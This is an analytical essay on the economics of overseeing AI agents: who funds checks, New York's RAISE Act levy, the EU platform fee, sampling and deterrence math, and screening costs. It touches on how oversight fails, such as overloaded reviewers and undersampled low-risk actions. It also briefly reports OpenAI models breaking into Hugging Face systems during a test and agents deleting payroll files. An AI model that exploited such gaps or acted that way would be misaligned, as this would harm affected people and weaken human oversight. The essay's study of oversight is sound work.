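In the table of gains, the company pays for its own errors. If a stranger bears the $2,000 cost of an error instead, the company keeps $20 per job without the check and $10 with it, so it skips the check. It would even give the agent the job in the bottom row, earning $20 each time while strangers lose an average of $100. Making users pay for checks does not correct this, and it gives them another reason to buy fewer.

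Shi and DiFranzo mention an AI booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. That passenger never saw the instruction and may not know that an agent was involved. Of their 63 documents, 30 clearly showed effects on outsiders, but only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action, and it dealt with AI design in general rather than a working agent. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the operator keeps the time saved, while users and outsiders have to prove that something went wrong.

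The law can make the deployer bear some of this harm, for instance through liability. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a system on the Act's high-risk list helps make decisions about them, so a rejected job applicant would at least know there was something to question. Most of the article's other protections depend on the deployer noticing a problem and reporting it, which is against its own interest.

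Private users have no such duties. The Act's definition of a deployer, which VDE, a German engineering association, quotes in its guidance, excludes anyone who uses AI for "a personal non-professional activity". So someone whose agent sells a car, haggles with strangers and handles their bank details has no oversight duty under Article 26, and the strangers have no say in how much checking the seller pays for.

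## The case for public oversight, paid for by taxes or a levy

When a stranger's AI agent cancels someone's travel, the passenger has no contract with the agent's owner or developer, and so can't pay either to check the agent more carefully. A government can require those checks, or do some of them itself, on behalf of everyone the agents might harm. Supporters of public oversight therefore argue that government should organise at least part of it and fund it through general taxes or a levy on the industry.

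### Oversight as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and its supplier cannot practically stop anyone from benefiting. A flood wall that protects one house in a valley also protects the neighbours, whether or not they helped pay for it.

Parts of AI oversight fit this description well. If investigators learn how a fraud ring spreads its activity over many chatbot accounts, every bank can use the finding without taking anything away from the others. If an alert leads the police to someone using a model to build a biological weapon, the people they save include many who have never used AI. Nobody could sell that protection by subscription, because people who refused to subscribe would have it anyway.

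*The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), by the economist Paul Samuelson, shows how to work out how much of a public good is worth buying. Since everyone benefits from the same unit, we add up what it is worth to each of them and compare the total with its cost. Suppose a team that studies the criminal use of AI agents costs $5 million a year, and its findings save each of 10,000 organisations $2,000. That is $20 million in all, so the team is worth funding. A second team at the same cost finds less and saves each organisation another $600, or $6 million in all, so it is worth funding too. A third would save only $300 each, or $3 million, which is less than it costs, so the best number of teams is two.

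On their own, the organisations might not pay for even one team. An organisation that received a tenth of the whole benefit would gain $2 million from the first team but would have to spend $5 million to get it. The 10,000 organisations could share the cost at $500 each, but agreements among so many often fail. A government can require them all to contribute.

The public-good argument for public funding works best for oversight work that many people can share, such as test methods, incident reports and studies of misuse. Much other oversight is not a public good. Computing power that screens one company's traffic can't screen another's at the same time, and much of the benefit may go to the company being screened, as when screening stops an AI agent from deleting its payroll. The argument therefore does much less to justify public payment for routine screening, although screening also protects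 some outsiders.

A public body can also act on its findings in ways that a private researcher can't, such as demanding records, fining a company or warning other governments. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a state office pass developers' incident reports to other public bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending such reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which could let several states learn from one investigation.

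Hospitals and rival developers would learn less, because the Act exempts the incident reports from the state's freedom of information law, and from 2028 the office will publish only anonymised, combined information about them once a year. These limits are reasonable, since a detailed report could reveal a trade secret or teach someone how to repeat an attack. But the public therefore gets only part of the knowledge that everyone could, in principle, share.

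### Paying from taxes

Britain pays for its AI Security Institute from general taxation. The institute, which tests leading models and researches ways to make them safer, began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. By 2025 its budget was about £66 million a year, or roughly £1 per person in the country.

Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, held the workshops on monitoring. It is also funded by taxes but gets much less. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in the 2024 budget, about three cents per American, though it is part of a larger standards agency that does other work on AI. Both governments set up their institutes without the power to order a company to withdraw a model. The institutes can test, advise and publish, but another part of government has to act on the results.

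The simplest argument for taxes is that roughly the same people pay and benefit. If oversight prevents a disaster, it protects people who have never used AI, and taxes are the only usual source of funding that nearly all of them pay into. Taxes also take more from people who can afford more, unlike a charge passed on in subscription prices.

A government can start spending tax money on oversight before it has decided whom to bill. Britain's AI taskforce was at work within months of ministers announcing it. A levy first needs a law defining who owes it, and companies will often dispute the definition.

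A levy on sales can't reach downloaded models running on private machines, but a publicly funded team can still study how criminals use them and warn the likely victims. Public money can also support basic research, which benefits developers that don't exist yet. New York's state university system, SUNY, is setting up a centre at Binghamton University for foundational research into the safety, security and transparency of AI, and wants it to be the country's only public academic centre of its kind.

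However, raising a dollar in tax costs the economy more than a dollar, because taxes discourage some work and investment. Estimates of this extra cost vary widely. If it is 30 cents per dollar, each $5 million team in the earlier example costs $6.5 million. The first team is still well worth funding, but the second saves only $6 million, so it no longer pays for itself.

### New York's levy on large developers

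Under a levy, a public body makes the decisions and the companies it supervises pay for its work. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on the oversight of frontier AI. New York's law makes the largest developers pay the cost of administering it.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". Only "large frontier developers" pay. These are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Section 1428, in the text published by the New York State Senate, forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement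 and paid their share of the costs. The statement names the company's main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years.

The state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, bills the large developers for the expense of administering the Act, including "all direct and indirect costs". It must divide this expense among them in "pro rata shares". The Act doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to, but the new office within the department can settle this by regulation. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the department's powers to make and enforce rules as broad.

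The department might divide the cost among developers by revenue, because it already recovers operating costs from insurers in proportion to the premiums they collect, and its staff would be familiar with such a charge. The method could matter a great deal to a developer just above the threshold. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and ten developers have $1 trillion of revenue between them. One with $600 million of revenue would pay $1 million under an equal split, but only $6,000 under a split by revenue.

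The money pays for fairly narrow oversight. The Act covers catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The office will register large developers, receive reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and collect regular summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their own models. It won't screen conversations, and it normally wouldn't deal with a hospital chatbot that leaked a patient's file. Developers will still have to pay for their own screening as well as the levy.

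EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November and that large developers must complete it by 1 January. A company that fails to register, or registers false information and doesn't correct it, risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. If a company doesn't pay its share, the office can charge it an amount equal to what it owes. The ban on operating in New York is probably a much greater threat than either charge.

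Taxpayers may still pay for some of the enforcement. The levy covers the cost of "administering" the RAISE Act's obligations, and it isn't clear whether that includes taking a developer to court. The attorney general is hiring a separate unit to bring cases under the Act and other AI safety laws. Penalties under the Act are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

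A levy on developers suits a single state better than a tax on its residents would. If New York's office discovers that a model helps people attack power stations, the warning is as useful in Ohio or Japan as in New York. New York's roughly 20 million residents would have little reason to pay taxes for everyone else's protection. Developers sell their services worldwide, so the cost of a levy falls on customers and shareholders in many places.

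A shared bill does little to reward careful companies. If one developer's incidents add $1 million to the office's costs, and ten developers split the bill equally, that developer pays only $100,000 of the extra and the other nine pay $900,000. The office could reduce this problem by billing each company for the hours its own case takes, but companies might then be more reluctant to report incidents.

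The levy also depends on a law that the federal government may challenge. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, as Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. If a court struck down the Act, the office would lose both its duties and its income from the levy. Meanwhile, StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the Act that would give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, and possibly limit computing resources.

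### The EU's fee for very large platforms

The European Union already charges technology companies for their own supervision. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with risks such as illegal content. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (about a tenth of the population). Since 2023 it has charged them an annual fee under Article 43 of the Act.

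Each year the Commission estimates what the supervision will cost and divides the amount according to each service's average monthly users in the EU. No provider has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide after-tax profit for the previous financial year, so a provider that made a loss owes nothing. The Commission divides the resulting shortfall among the other providers, up to their own caps.

Suppose supervision costs €10 million and there are three platforms:

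| Platform | EU users | Net income | Share by users | Cap | Fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200 million | €20 billion | €4 million | €10 million | €9 million |
| B | 200 million | a loss | €4 million | €0 | €0 |
| C | 100 million | €2 billion | €2 million | €1 million | €1 million |

Platforms A and B have the same number of users and may need the same amount of supervision, but A pays 90% of the total and B pays nothing.

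Something like this happened with the first year's fees, which came to about €45 million. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had to pay about €11 million of that. Its net income in 2022 was $23.2 billion, so its fee was close to the cap. Meta complained that loss-making rivals paid nothing, even if they had many users, and that other companies had to make up the difference. Amazon had more than $500 billion of revenue in 2022 but made a net loss, largely because its shares in the electric car maker Rivian had fallen in value. That reduced its cap for the first fee to zero, though the loss was unrelated to how much supervision Amazon's online shop needed.

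Meta and TikTok went to court over their fees. On 10 September 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled the decisions that set them. The Commission had included its method for counting users in the individual decisions it sent to companies. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

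This was a procedural victory. The judges left the fee in place and kept the effects of the annulled decisions for up to twelve months so that the Commission could correct the mistake. To do so, the Commission had to set out its method for counting users in a delegated act and then issue new fee decisions based on it. The proportional shares and the profit cap did not have to change, because they come from the Digital Services Act itself.

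Even so, the case is a useful warning for anyone designing an AI levy. TikTok had argued that the Commission counted some people twice if they used both a phone and a computer. Counting AI users would be harder still, because one account can run a thousand agents, and someone using a company's chatbot may have no account with the model's developer. If New York's office writes its formula into a regulation, it will at least be using roughly the kind of legal instrument that the EU judges thought such a formula belonged in.

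### What a cap on profits would mean for AI companies

A profit-based cap like the EU's would excuse some of the most important AI companies. OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of about $3.7 billion, so under the EU's rule it would have owed nothing the following year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion of profit in 2024, nearly all of it from businesses other than AI, such as advertising, and its fee would have been capped at $50 million.

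The cap would also give companies an incentive to spend more on training, since that can turn a profit into a loss and could reduce their fee to zero. A company might then pay nothing in the years when it was building its most capable models. If every leading developer did this, nobody would have to pay the levy, and taxpayers would have to make up the difference or accept less supervision.

There is a reasonable case for some cap, because it stops a regulator from billing companies more than they can afford and keeps a large platform run by a charity, which makes little or no profit, from paying as much as one funded by advertising. But a company that makes a loss can still have money. Investors gave OpenAI billions of dollars, and a fee of 0.05% of its 2024 revenue would have been $1.85 million, which is tiny beside its $5 billion loss. A cap based on revenue would protect small companies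 about as well as one based on profit, without exempting large companies that are investing heavily.

New York's Act avoids this problem because its threshold depends on gross revenue and section 1428 sets no cap based on profit, so a developer with $4 billion of revenue and a $5 billion loss has to pay. But a company could raise billions from investors, train a model above the computing limit and sell so little that it stays below the revenue threshold. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, like every frontier developer the Act covers, but its larger competitors would pay for the office that reads the reports.

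### Depending on the companies that pay

A regulator funded by fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. The best-known example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US agency that supervised savings banks and was funded by their fees. Washington Mutual, its largest payer, provided between 12% and 15% of its revenue. A Senate investigation later found that the agency's examiners had identified serious problems with the bank's mortgage lending year after year, but that the agency had done little to stop them. Washington Mutual's collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history, and Congress abolished the agency two years later.

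An AI levy would probably have even fewer payers. If five developers shared New York's bill equally, each would provide 20% of the office's income, more than Washington Mutual provided to its supervisor. But a US savings bank could change its legal form and move to a different regulator, taking its fees with it, so the agency had a reason to make itself attractive to banks. A developer can avoid New York's office only by keeping its models out of the state, and the other developers would then have to cover its share, so the office's total income need not fall.

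The independence of a public oversight office depends more on whether developers can withhold its funding than on where the funding comes from. A company can drop an auditor that it chooses and pays, but it has little leverage over an office funded by a compulsory charge that covers whatever the work costs. The office could still become too close to developers in other ways, for example if its staff hope to work for them later.

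Tax-funded bodies depend on the government of the day. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security. In June the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary presented the change as a move away from excessive regulation. Voters may have wanted both changes, but a body that relies on an annual budget vote can lose its money or purpose after an election even if the risks haven't changed. A levy written into law offers some protection, because a government would have to change the law to stop collecting it.

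### Public money and private risk

Taxes have a further drawback, which follows from the polluter-pays principle. They can keep a product on the market that isn't worth its full cost. Suppose a service for autonomous trading agents is worth $100 million a year more than it costs to run, but needs $120 million a year of oversight to keep it safe. Society would be $20 million a year better off without it. The company will close the service if it has to pay for the oversight, but if taxpayers pay, it will keep the service open and take its share of the $100 million.

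Companies may also test their models less if they expect a public body to do it. A developer under pressure to release a model could cut its own tests because a government institute found no problems, even though the institute may have had only a few weeks with the model.

Defenders of tax funding can accept most of this, because the argument applies mainly to oversight that one identifiable product makes necessary. It is a much weaker argument against funding a study of how criminals use downloaded models, since no single company causes that cost and any company could use the results. A levy addresses the subsidy more directly, but only in part. Under New York's shares, developers as a group will pay for the office, but the trading service won't pay for the extra work it causes unless the shares depend on risk.

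### Public budgets and growing traffic

Public bodies also tend to grow more slowly than AI use. In September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect, New York announced the first full-time employee of DIGIT, the office that will administer the act. Spangler reports that the new hire, Marc Gilman, is a lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company and will be DIGIT's deputy director.

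The department has some record of expanding quickly by government standards. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, told legislators that the department had tripled the number of people regulating virtual currency while she led that work, a period of up to four years. But if AI traffic kept growing fivefold a year, it would be 625 times as large after four years.

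If a screening model cost five cents per million tokens, a public body would spend roughly $28.5 million a week to screen all of the 570 trillion or so tokens that Google's API and OpenRouter handle weekly. At that rate, the British institute's annual budget of £66 million would last about three weeks. After another year of fivefold growth, it would last about four days, unless screening had become cheaper.

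A levy makes it easier to increase the oversight budget, because charging developers more takes no money from schools or hospitals. New York's levy covers the actual cost of administering the Act, although legislators normally still have to authorise a state office's spending. Hiring is still slow, because a public office competes for experts with the developers it supervises.

The lag matters less if the public body audits the companies' own screening. Its inspectors could ask each developer for its screening results, rerun the screen on a small sample of the traffic, and investigate any differences. Most of that work would grow with the number of developers and the variety of their products rather than with traffic.

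## How much checking must grow when volume grows

A public inspector who checks 30,000 randomly chosen actions by a company's AI agents can estimate their failure rate almost as precisely when the agents take a billion actions as when they take a million. But those checks would catch about 3% of the failures among a million actions and only 0.003% among a billion. How fast the cost of oversight grows with AI use therefore depends on whether the payer wants to measure how often AI fails, catch the failures, or deter people and companies from causing them.

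### Measuring a failure rate

Suppose a share *p* of all actions fail, and that the inspector always recognises a failure. A randomly chosen action is fine with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* randomly chosen actions are all fine with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this probability has to be 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. If one action in 10,000 fails, the inspector needs about 30,000 checks. An inspector who finds no failures in 30,000 checks can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000.

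The total number of actions doesn't appear in the formula, and it matters only when the sample is a large part of the total. Among 100,000 actions with ten failures, for instance, about 25,900 checks are enough. For this reason, NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual for plant-health inspectors, has separate methods for small and large shipments.

A precise estimate takes more work than finding one failure, because the typical error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures found. An error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or a million checks if one in 10,000 fails. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) wanted an error below 5% for behaviours as rare as one response in 100,000, so they generated 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all. They could do this because they used a very small model, limited each response to 50 tokens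 and had software search the text for fixed patterns, whereas people could not check a billion agent actions.

Still, a public body could measure failure rates on a budget that barely grows with traffic. Its costs would rise with the number of separate rates it measured. Fifty products would need fifty samples of 30,000 checks each, or 1.5 million checks in total.

This advantage disappears if the public will tolerate a fixed number of failures rather than a fixed rate. Suppose the limit is ten serious failures a year. If agents take a million actions a year, the limit is a rate of one in 100,000, and the inspector needs about 259,000 checks for a 95% chance of noticing that the agents have reached it. If they take a billion, the rate is one in 100 million, and the inspector needs about 259 million checks. The inspector must check about 26% of actions in both cases, so the number of checks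 grows in proportion to the number of actions.

Developers can sometimes measure rare failures with far fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the altered version gives it once in ten. About 50 of 500 answers from the altered version will be harmful. Each is a thousand times more likely than from the original model, so each counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is therefore 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or one in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

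It requires access to the model's internals, which most deployers lack. It also measures the risk from a particular request, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording can change that risk by several orders of magnitude, so a developer would still need to know what people ask. The altered model may also fail in different ways from the original. Xun and colleagues tested several ways of producing rare behaviours on demand and found none that was both efficient and faithful to how the original model produces them.

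In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, and extrapolated from the riskiest requests to larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to release a model, but a forecast of one in 1,000 could still mean an actual risk anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

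### Catching failures

At a failure rate of one in 10,000, the inspector's 30,000 checks find about three failures. A billion actions contain about 100,000 failures, so nearly all of them go unnoticed. A random sample includes each action with the same probability, so the inspector has to check 95% of all actions to have a 95% chance of catching one particular bad action.

| Actions | Failures | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing any failure | Checks for a 95% chance of catching a particular failure |
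| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 10 | 25,900 | 95,000 |
| 1 million | 100 | 29,500 | 950,000 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 30,000 | 950 million |

The share of actions that must be checked can be much smaller when the harm takes many actions. Suppose an inspector checks a random 1% of all actions and a fraud ring sends 500 messages. The chance that the inspector sees at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. But an agent can delete a company's only payroll file in one action, which the inspector has a 1% chance of seeing.

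Nuclear inspectors plan their samples around this difference. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country has removed enough material to matter for a weapon, which it calls a significant quantity. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the agency considers the chance of finding at least one falsified item when enough items have been falsified to supply that quantity. If a country would have to falsify 20 of 1,000 containers, inspectors need to check about 138 for a 95% chance of finding one. If two containers would be enough, they need to check about 777. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines this harder case, in which the country empties as few containers as possible.

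If the payer wants a fixed standard of reliability, people must also review a roughly constant share of the AI's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On a million tasks, that is a difference of 96,000 reviews. Choosing a system whose errors are easier to find could therefore save more than choosing a slightly more accurate one.

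These calculations are optimistic, because reviewers miss things. If they recognise only 80% of failures, even checking every action gives only an 80% chance of catching a particular one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks rather than looking for evidence of what might be wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known errors into the work to measure how many reviewers catch. Without such a test, a company that pays for more reviews can't tell how much protection it is getting.

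Whoever pays to catch failures therefore needs income that grows with AI use. A developer or deployer that earns money on each task is better able to pay than a regulator with a fixed annual budget, even as token prices fall.

### Deterring misconduct

Checks can also prevent misconduct that they would never have caught, if people expect them. The economist Becker (1968) assumed that someone commits an offence when its expected benefit is greater than that of using the time and money in another way. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, misconduct doesn't pay if

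probability of an audit × penalty ≥ gain from misconduct

Suppose the law requires a deployer to have a person check each job, and each check costs $10. If the penalty for a skipped check is $200 and auditors can always tell whether a check was skipped, auditing 5% of jobs removes the gain from skipping, because the expected penalty (0.05 × $200) equals the $10 saved. That takes 500 audits for 10,000 jobs and 50,000 for a million, so the number of audits rises in proportion to volume.

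A higher penalty could replace some of the audits. If the regulator still did only 500 audits when there were a million jobs, it would audit 0.05% of them, and the penalty would have to be $20,000 for each skipped $10 check. Becker recognised that combining a lower chance of punishment with a higher penalty could save enforcement costs, but noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very severe. A small business might also be unable to pay.

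Evidence from ordinary crime suggests that raising penalties is a poor substitute for catching more people. Durlauf and Nagin conclude that certainty of punishment has a large deterrent effect, while long mandatory prison sentences are hard to justify as a way of preventing crime. This evidence only partly applies to companies, which may respond to fines more rationally than burglars respond to the threat of prison. But the chance of punishment can be very low for financial crime too. According to *The policy construction of illegal markets*, US courts convict barely 1,000 people a year of money laundering, although many tens of thousands probably launder significant amounts. If the number were 50,000, each would have about a 2% chance of conviction in a year, and the penalty would have to be fifty times the yearly gain for the expected penalty to equal that gain.

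A large company that breaks a rule as a matter of policy is much easier to deter. Suppose one deployer runs a million jobs and skips the check on 5% of them, saving $500,000. An inspector who audits 60 randomly chosen jobs will find three skipped checks on average, and has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspector can then estimate how many checks the company skipped in total and fine it $20 for each, or about $1 million.

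This is Becker's exchange of fewer audits for a higher penalty, since each skipped check the inspector finds costs the company about $333,000. It works because one company is responsible for all the jobs and can pay. So small a sample would make the fine imprecise, but 600 audits would bring the typical error below 20%, and the same 600 would be enough for a billion jobs. The cost of deterring companies this way depends mainly on how many companies there are. The approach doesn't work for millions of private users who each decide what to do with their own agents.

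### Auditing only some reports

An auditor can save more by using a report's contents to decide whether to audit it. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers agreements, such as a business loan, in which only one party knows how much money it has and the other must pay for an audit to find out. If the business pays the agreed $100,000, the lender has no reason to examine its accounts. If it says it can pay only $60,000, the lender audits it and takes what the agreement allows. The business can't gain by understating how much it has, because doing so triggers an audit. Townsend showed that, under certain assumptions, the best agreement of this kind requires an audit only when the reported result is low.

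Townsend then found that random audits can do even better. The lender can skip some audits of low reports as long as the threat of an audit still keeps the business honest. Townsend's examples of partly random audits were bank inspections, tax audits and companies' checks on their own divisions.

A regulator could apply this to AI by auditing claims that reduce a deployer's duties. Suppose 900 of 1,000 deployers declare that their agents do only low-risk work, which saves each of them $50,000 a year in oversight, and the other 100 admit to high-risk work and accept the full duties. If the penalty for a false declaration is $500,000, the regulator has to audit 10% of the low-risk declarations, or 90 deployers, and none of the high-risk ones. The number of audits rises with the number of deployers rather than the number of agent actions. But the auditor needs good logs to establish the truth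 afterwards, and a deployer can't report a failure it never noticed.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) extends the idea to many people who can each choose among several false reports, and assumes the worst about how they will behave. The auditor checks each type of report at its own rate, because liars will choose the false report with the highest expected payoff. If one false claim gains $100 and another gains $5,000, and the penalty for either is $50,000, audit rates of 0.2% and 10% make both unprofitable. With 990,000 small claims and 10,000 large ones, the auditor needs 2,980 audits, compared with 100,000 if it checked 10% of everything. The total still rises in proportion to the number of claims.

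### When violations swamp the enforcers

If the audit budget stays fixed while AI use grows, deterrence can collapse suddenly. Kleiman (2005) points out in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report on crime control, that the cost of maintaining a given risk of punishment is proportional to the number of offences. Once there are more offences than enforcers can handle, each offender's risk falls, which encourages more offences.

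Suppose a regulator can punish 100 deployers a year, skipping the required oversight saves $10,000, and the penalty is $150,000. With 1,000 violators, each has a 10% chance of punishment and an expected penalty of $15,000, so complying is cheaper and the number of violators falls. With 2,000, the expected penalty is only $7,500, so breaking the rule is cheaper and more deployers will do it. The expected penalty equals the savings at 1,500 violators. If 1% of deployers break the rule, growth from 100,000 to 200,000 deployers is enough to pass that threshold, even though the rate of violation hasn't changed.

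Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer worked out the theory in a 2009 paper, which Kleiman summarised the same year in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*. In a simple example, Al and Bob can each spend $10 to comply with a rule or risk a $15 penalty, but the authorities can punish only one person at a time. If both break the rule, each expects to pay $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both break it. If the authorities could punish two people at once, both would comply and neither would pay a penalty, so more capacity to punish can lead to less punishment.

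The authorities can get the same result without more capacity by announcing that they will punish Al first. Al then complies, which leaves Bob as the only possible target, so he complies too. An AI regulator could similarly announce that it would start with deployers of agents that make payments, and move on to other deployers once those complied.

The remedy depends on people noticing the threat and responding sensibly to it. Kleiman cited HOPE, a Hawaiian probation programme, as evidence that the remedy can work, but a later trial of similar programmes in four other states found no overall reduction in rearrests. A regulator that concentrates on payments also has to leave other uses less protected for a time.

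Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggested that requests for approval can swamp people too. A safeguard that refers five hundred actions a day to a person may therefore protect less than one that refers five, according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026). The paper also reports a test in which reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A failure rate means little if reviewers disagree about what counts as a failure.

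### What a penalty does to a model

Becker's theory is about people and companies that respond to incentives. A fine on a developer affects how its released model behaves only if the developer then changes the model or its safeguards, which it can't do for copies that people have already downloaded.

Rewards and penalties can act on a model directly during training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's approach to two models, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to have an answer examined. The paper uses "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, not that the model consciously weighs rewards.

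At the balance point in the basic model, the audit rate equals the gain from a bad answer divided by the difference between the reward for a good answer and the penalty for a bad one. If the gain is 2 and the difference is 10, the audit rate is 20%. The share of good answers at this point depends only on the auditing model's rewards. If it gets 5 for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for a false alarm and loses another 1 for every audit, the share is (5 − 1)/(5 + 1), or 67%.

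Doubling the difference to 20 cuts the audit rate to 10% but leaves the share of good answers at 67%. The heavier penalty discourages bad answers, but this reduces the auditing model's incentive to look for them, and the drop in auditing cancels the benefit. Raising the reward for catching a bad answer from 5 to 11 would increase the share of good answers to 83%. Similarly, a human regulator may achieve little by raising fines if auditors then check less.

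Training doesn't settle at this balance point by itself, so Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards as it went on. This reduced a small coding model's rate of confidently wrong answers by up to 52%. The experiment shows that audits can improve a model through training, but not whether fining a company would have the same effect or how much auditing a much larger model would need.

### Clustered, grave and unusual failures

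The sampling formula treats each check as an independent draw, but agents' failures often come in clusters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes how one error can cause several later ones, and how an agent can keep a faulty result and reuse it. Suppose a billion actions fall into ten million sessions of 100 actions, and all 100,000 failures occur in 1,000 sessions where every action fails. An inspector who picks single actions at random still needs to check about 30,000. But if judging each action requires reading its whole session, the inspector would have to read about 30,000 sessions, or three million actions. Reading 300 sessions would also cover 30,000 actions, but the chance of finding a failure would be only 3%.

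When failures come in clusters, finding one makes it easier to find the rest, because an investigator who discovers a faulty result can look for every later action that used it.

Sampling is least useful for failures that are both very rare and very harmful. If one action in a billion causes a disaster, an inspector needs three billion checks for a 95% chance of seeing it, and by then the disaster has probably happened. Xun and colleagues give the example of OpenAI models that broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Because even one such event is too many, the money is better spent on limiting what agents can do, or on checking every action of a dangerous kind before it takes effect.

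Some failures appear only in unusual conditions. A random sample from November won't include the mistakes a payroll agent makes only at the end of the tax year. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that requests after release will resemble those in the tests, but acknowledge that they may not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, because agents are meant to work in many settings without step-by-step instructions. Criminals also change their methods once they learn what inspectors look for, so last month's failure rate may be a poor guide to next month's.

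### Weighting the sample towards risk

An inspector who knows where failures are likely can catch many more of them than by sampling at random. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 10,000 are payments. One in 200 payments fails, and one in 100,000 other actions fails, so there are about 50 failed payments and ten other failures. With 10,000 checks, a random sample catches 0.6 failures on average. If the inspector spends 9,000 of those checks on payments and 1,000 on everything else, they catch 45 on average.

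The inspector can still estimate the overall failure rate by weighting the results. Each failure among the 1,000 other actions counts as 990, because the inspector checked one in 990 of them, while each failed payment counts as only 1.1. The estimate is good for payments but poor for the rest. Even if the inspector finds no failures among the 1,000 other actions, their true failure rate could be as high as three in 1,000, which would mean almost 3,000 undetected failures. The inspector should therefore keep sampling the actions labeled low-risk, in case the label is wrong or criminals start to exploit it.

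Human reviewers can likewise concentrate on actions that are hard to reverse, as Shi and DiFranzo propose. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that each reviewer should have a maximum workload.

Anthropic found that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible actions. If that share held, a billion actions would include eight million irreversible ones. Checking each of those for a minute would take about 74 full-time reviewers, compared with nearly 9,300 to check all billion actions. If volume rose fivefold, the 74 reviewers would become about 370, so risk weighting greatly reduces the cost of checking but doesn't stop it from growing. For the other 99.2% of actions, the main alternative to sampling is automated screening cheap enough to cover them all.

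## What it costs to screen every action and review the alerts

Screening every action is affordable only if each check costs very little, and very cheap checks tend to raise many false alarms. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but using one to check every action could double the computing bill, according to the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Developers therefore run a cheap check on everything, run a better one on whatever looks suspicious, and have people review the few cases that remain.

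### Screening in two stages

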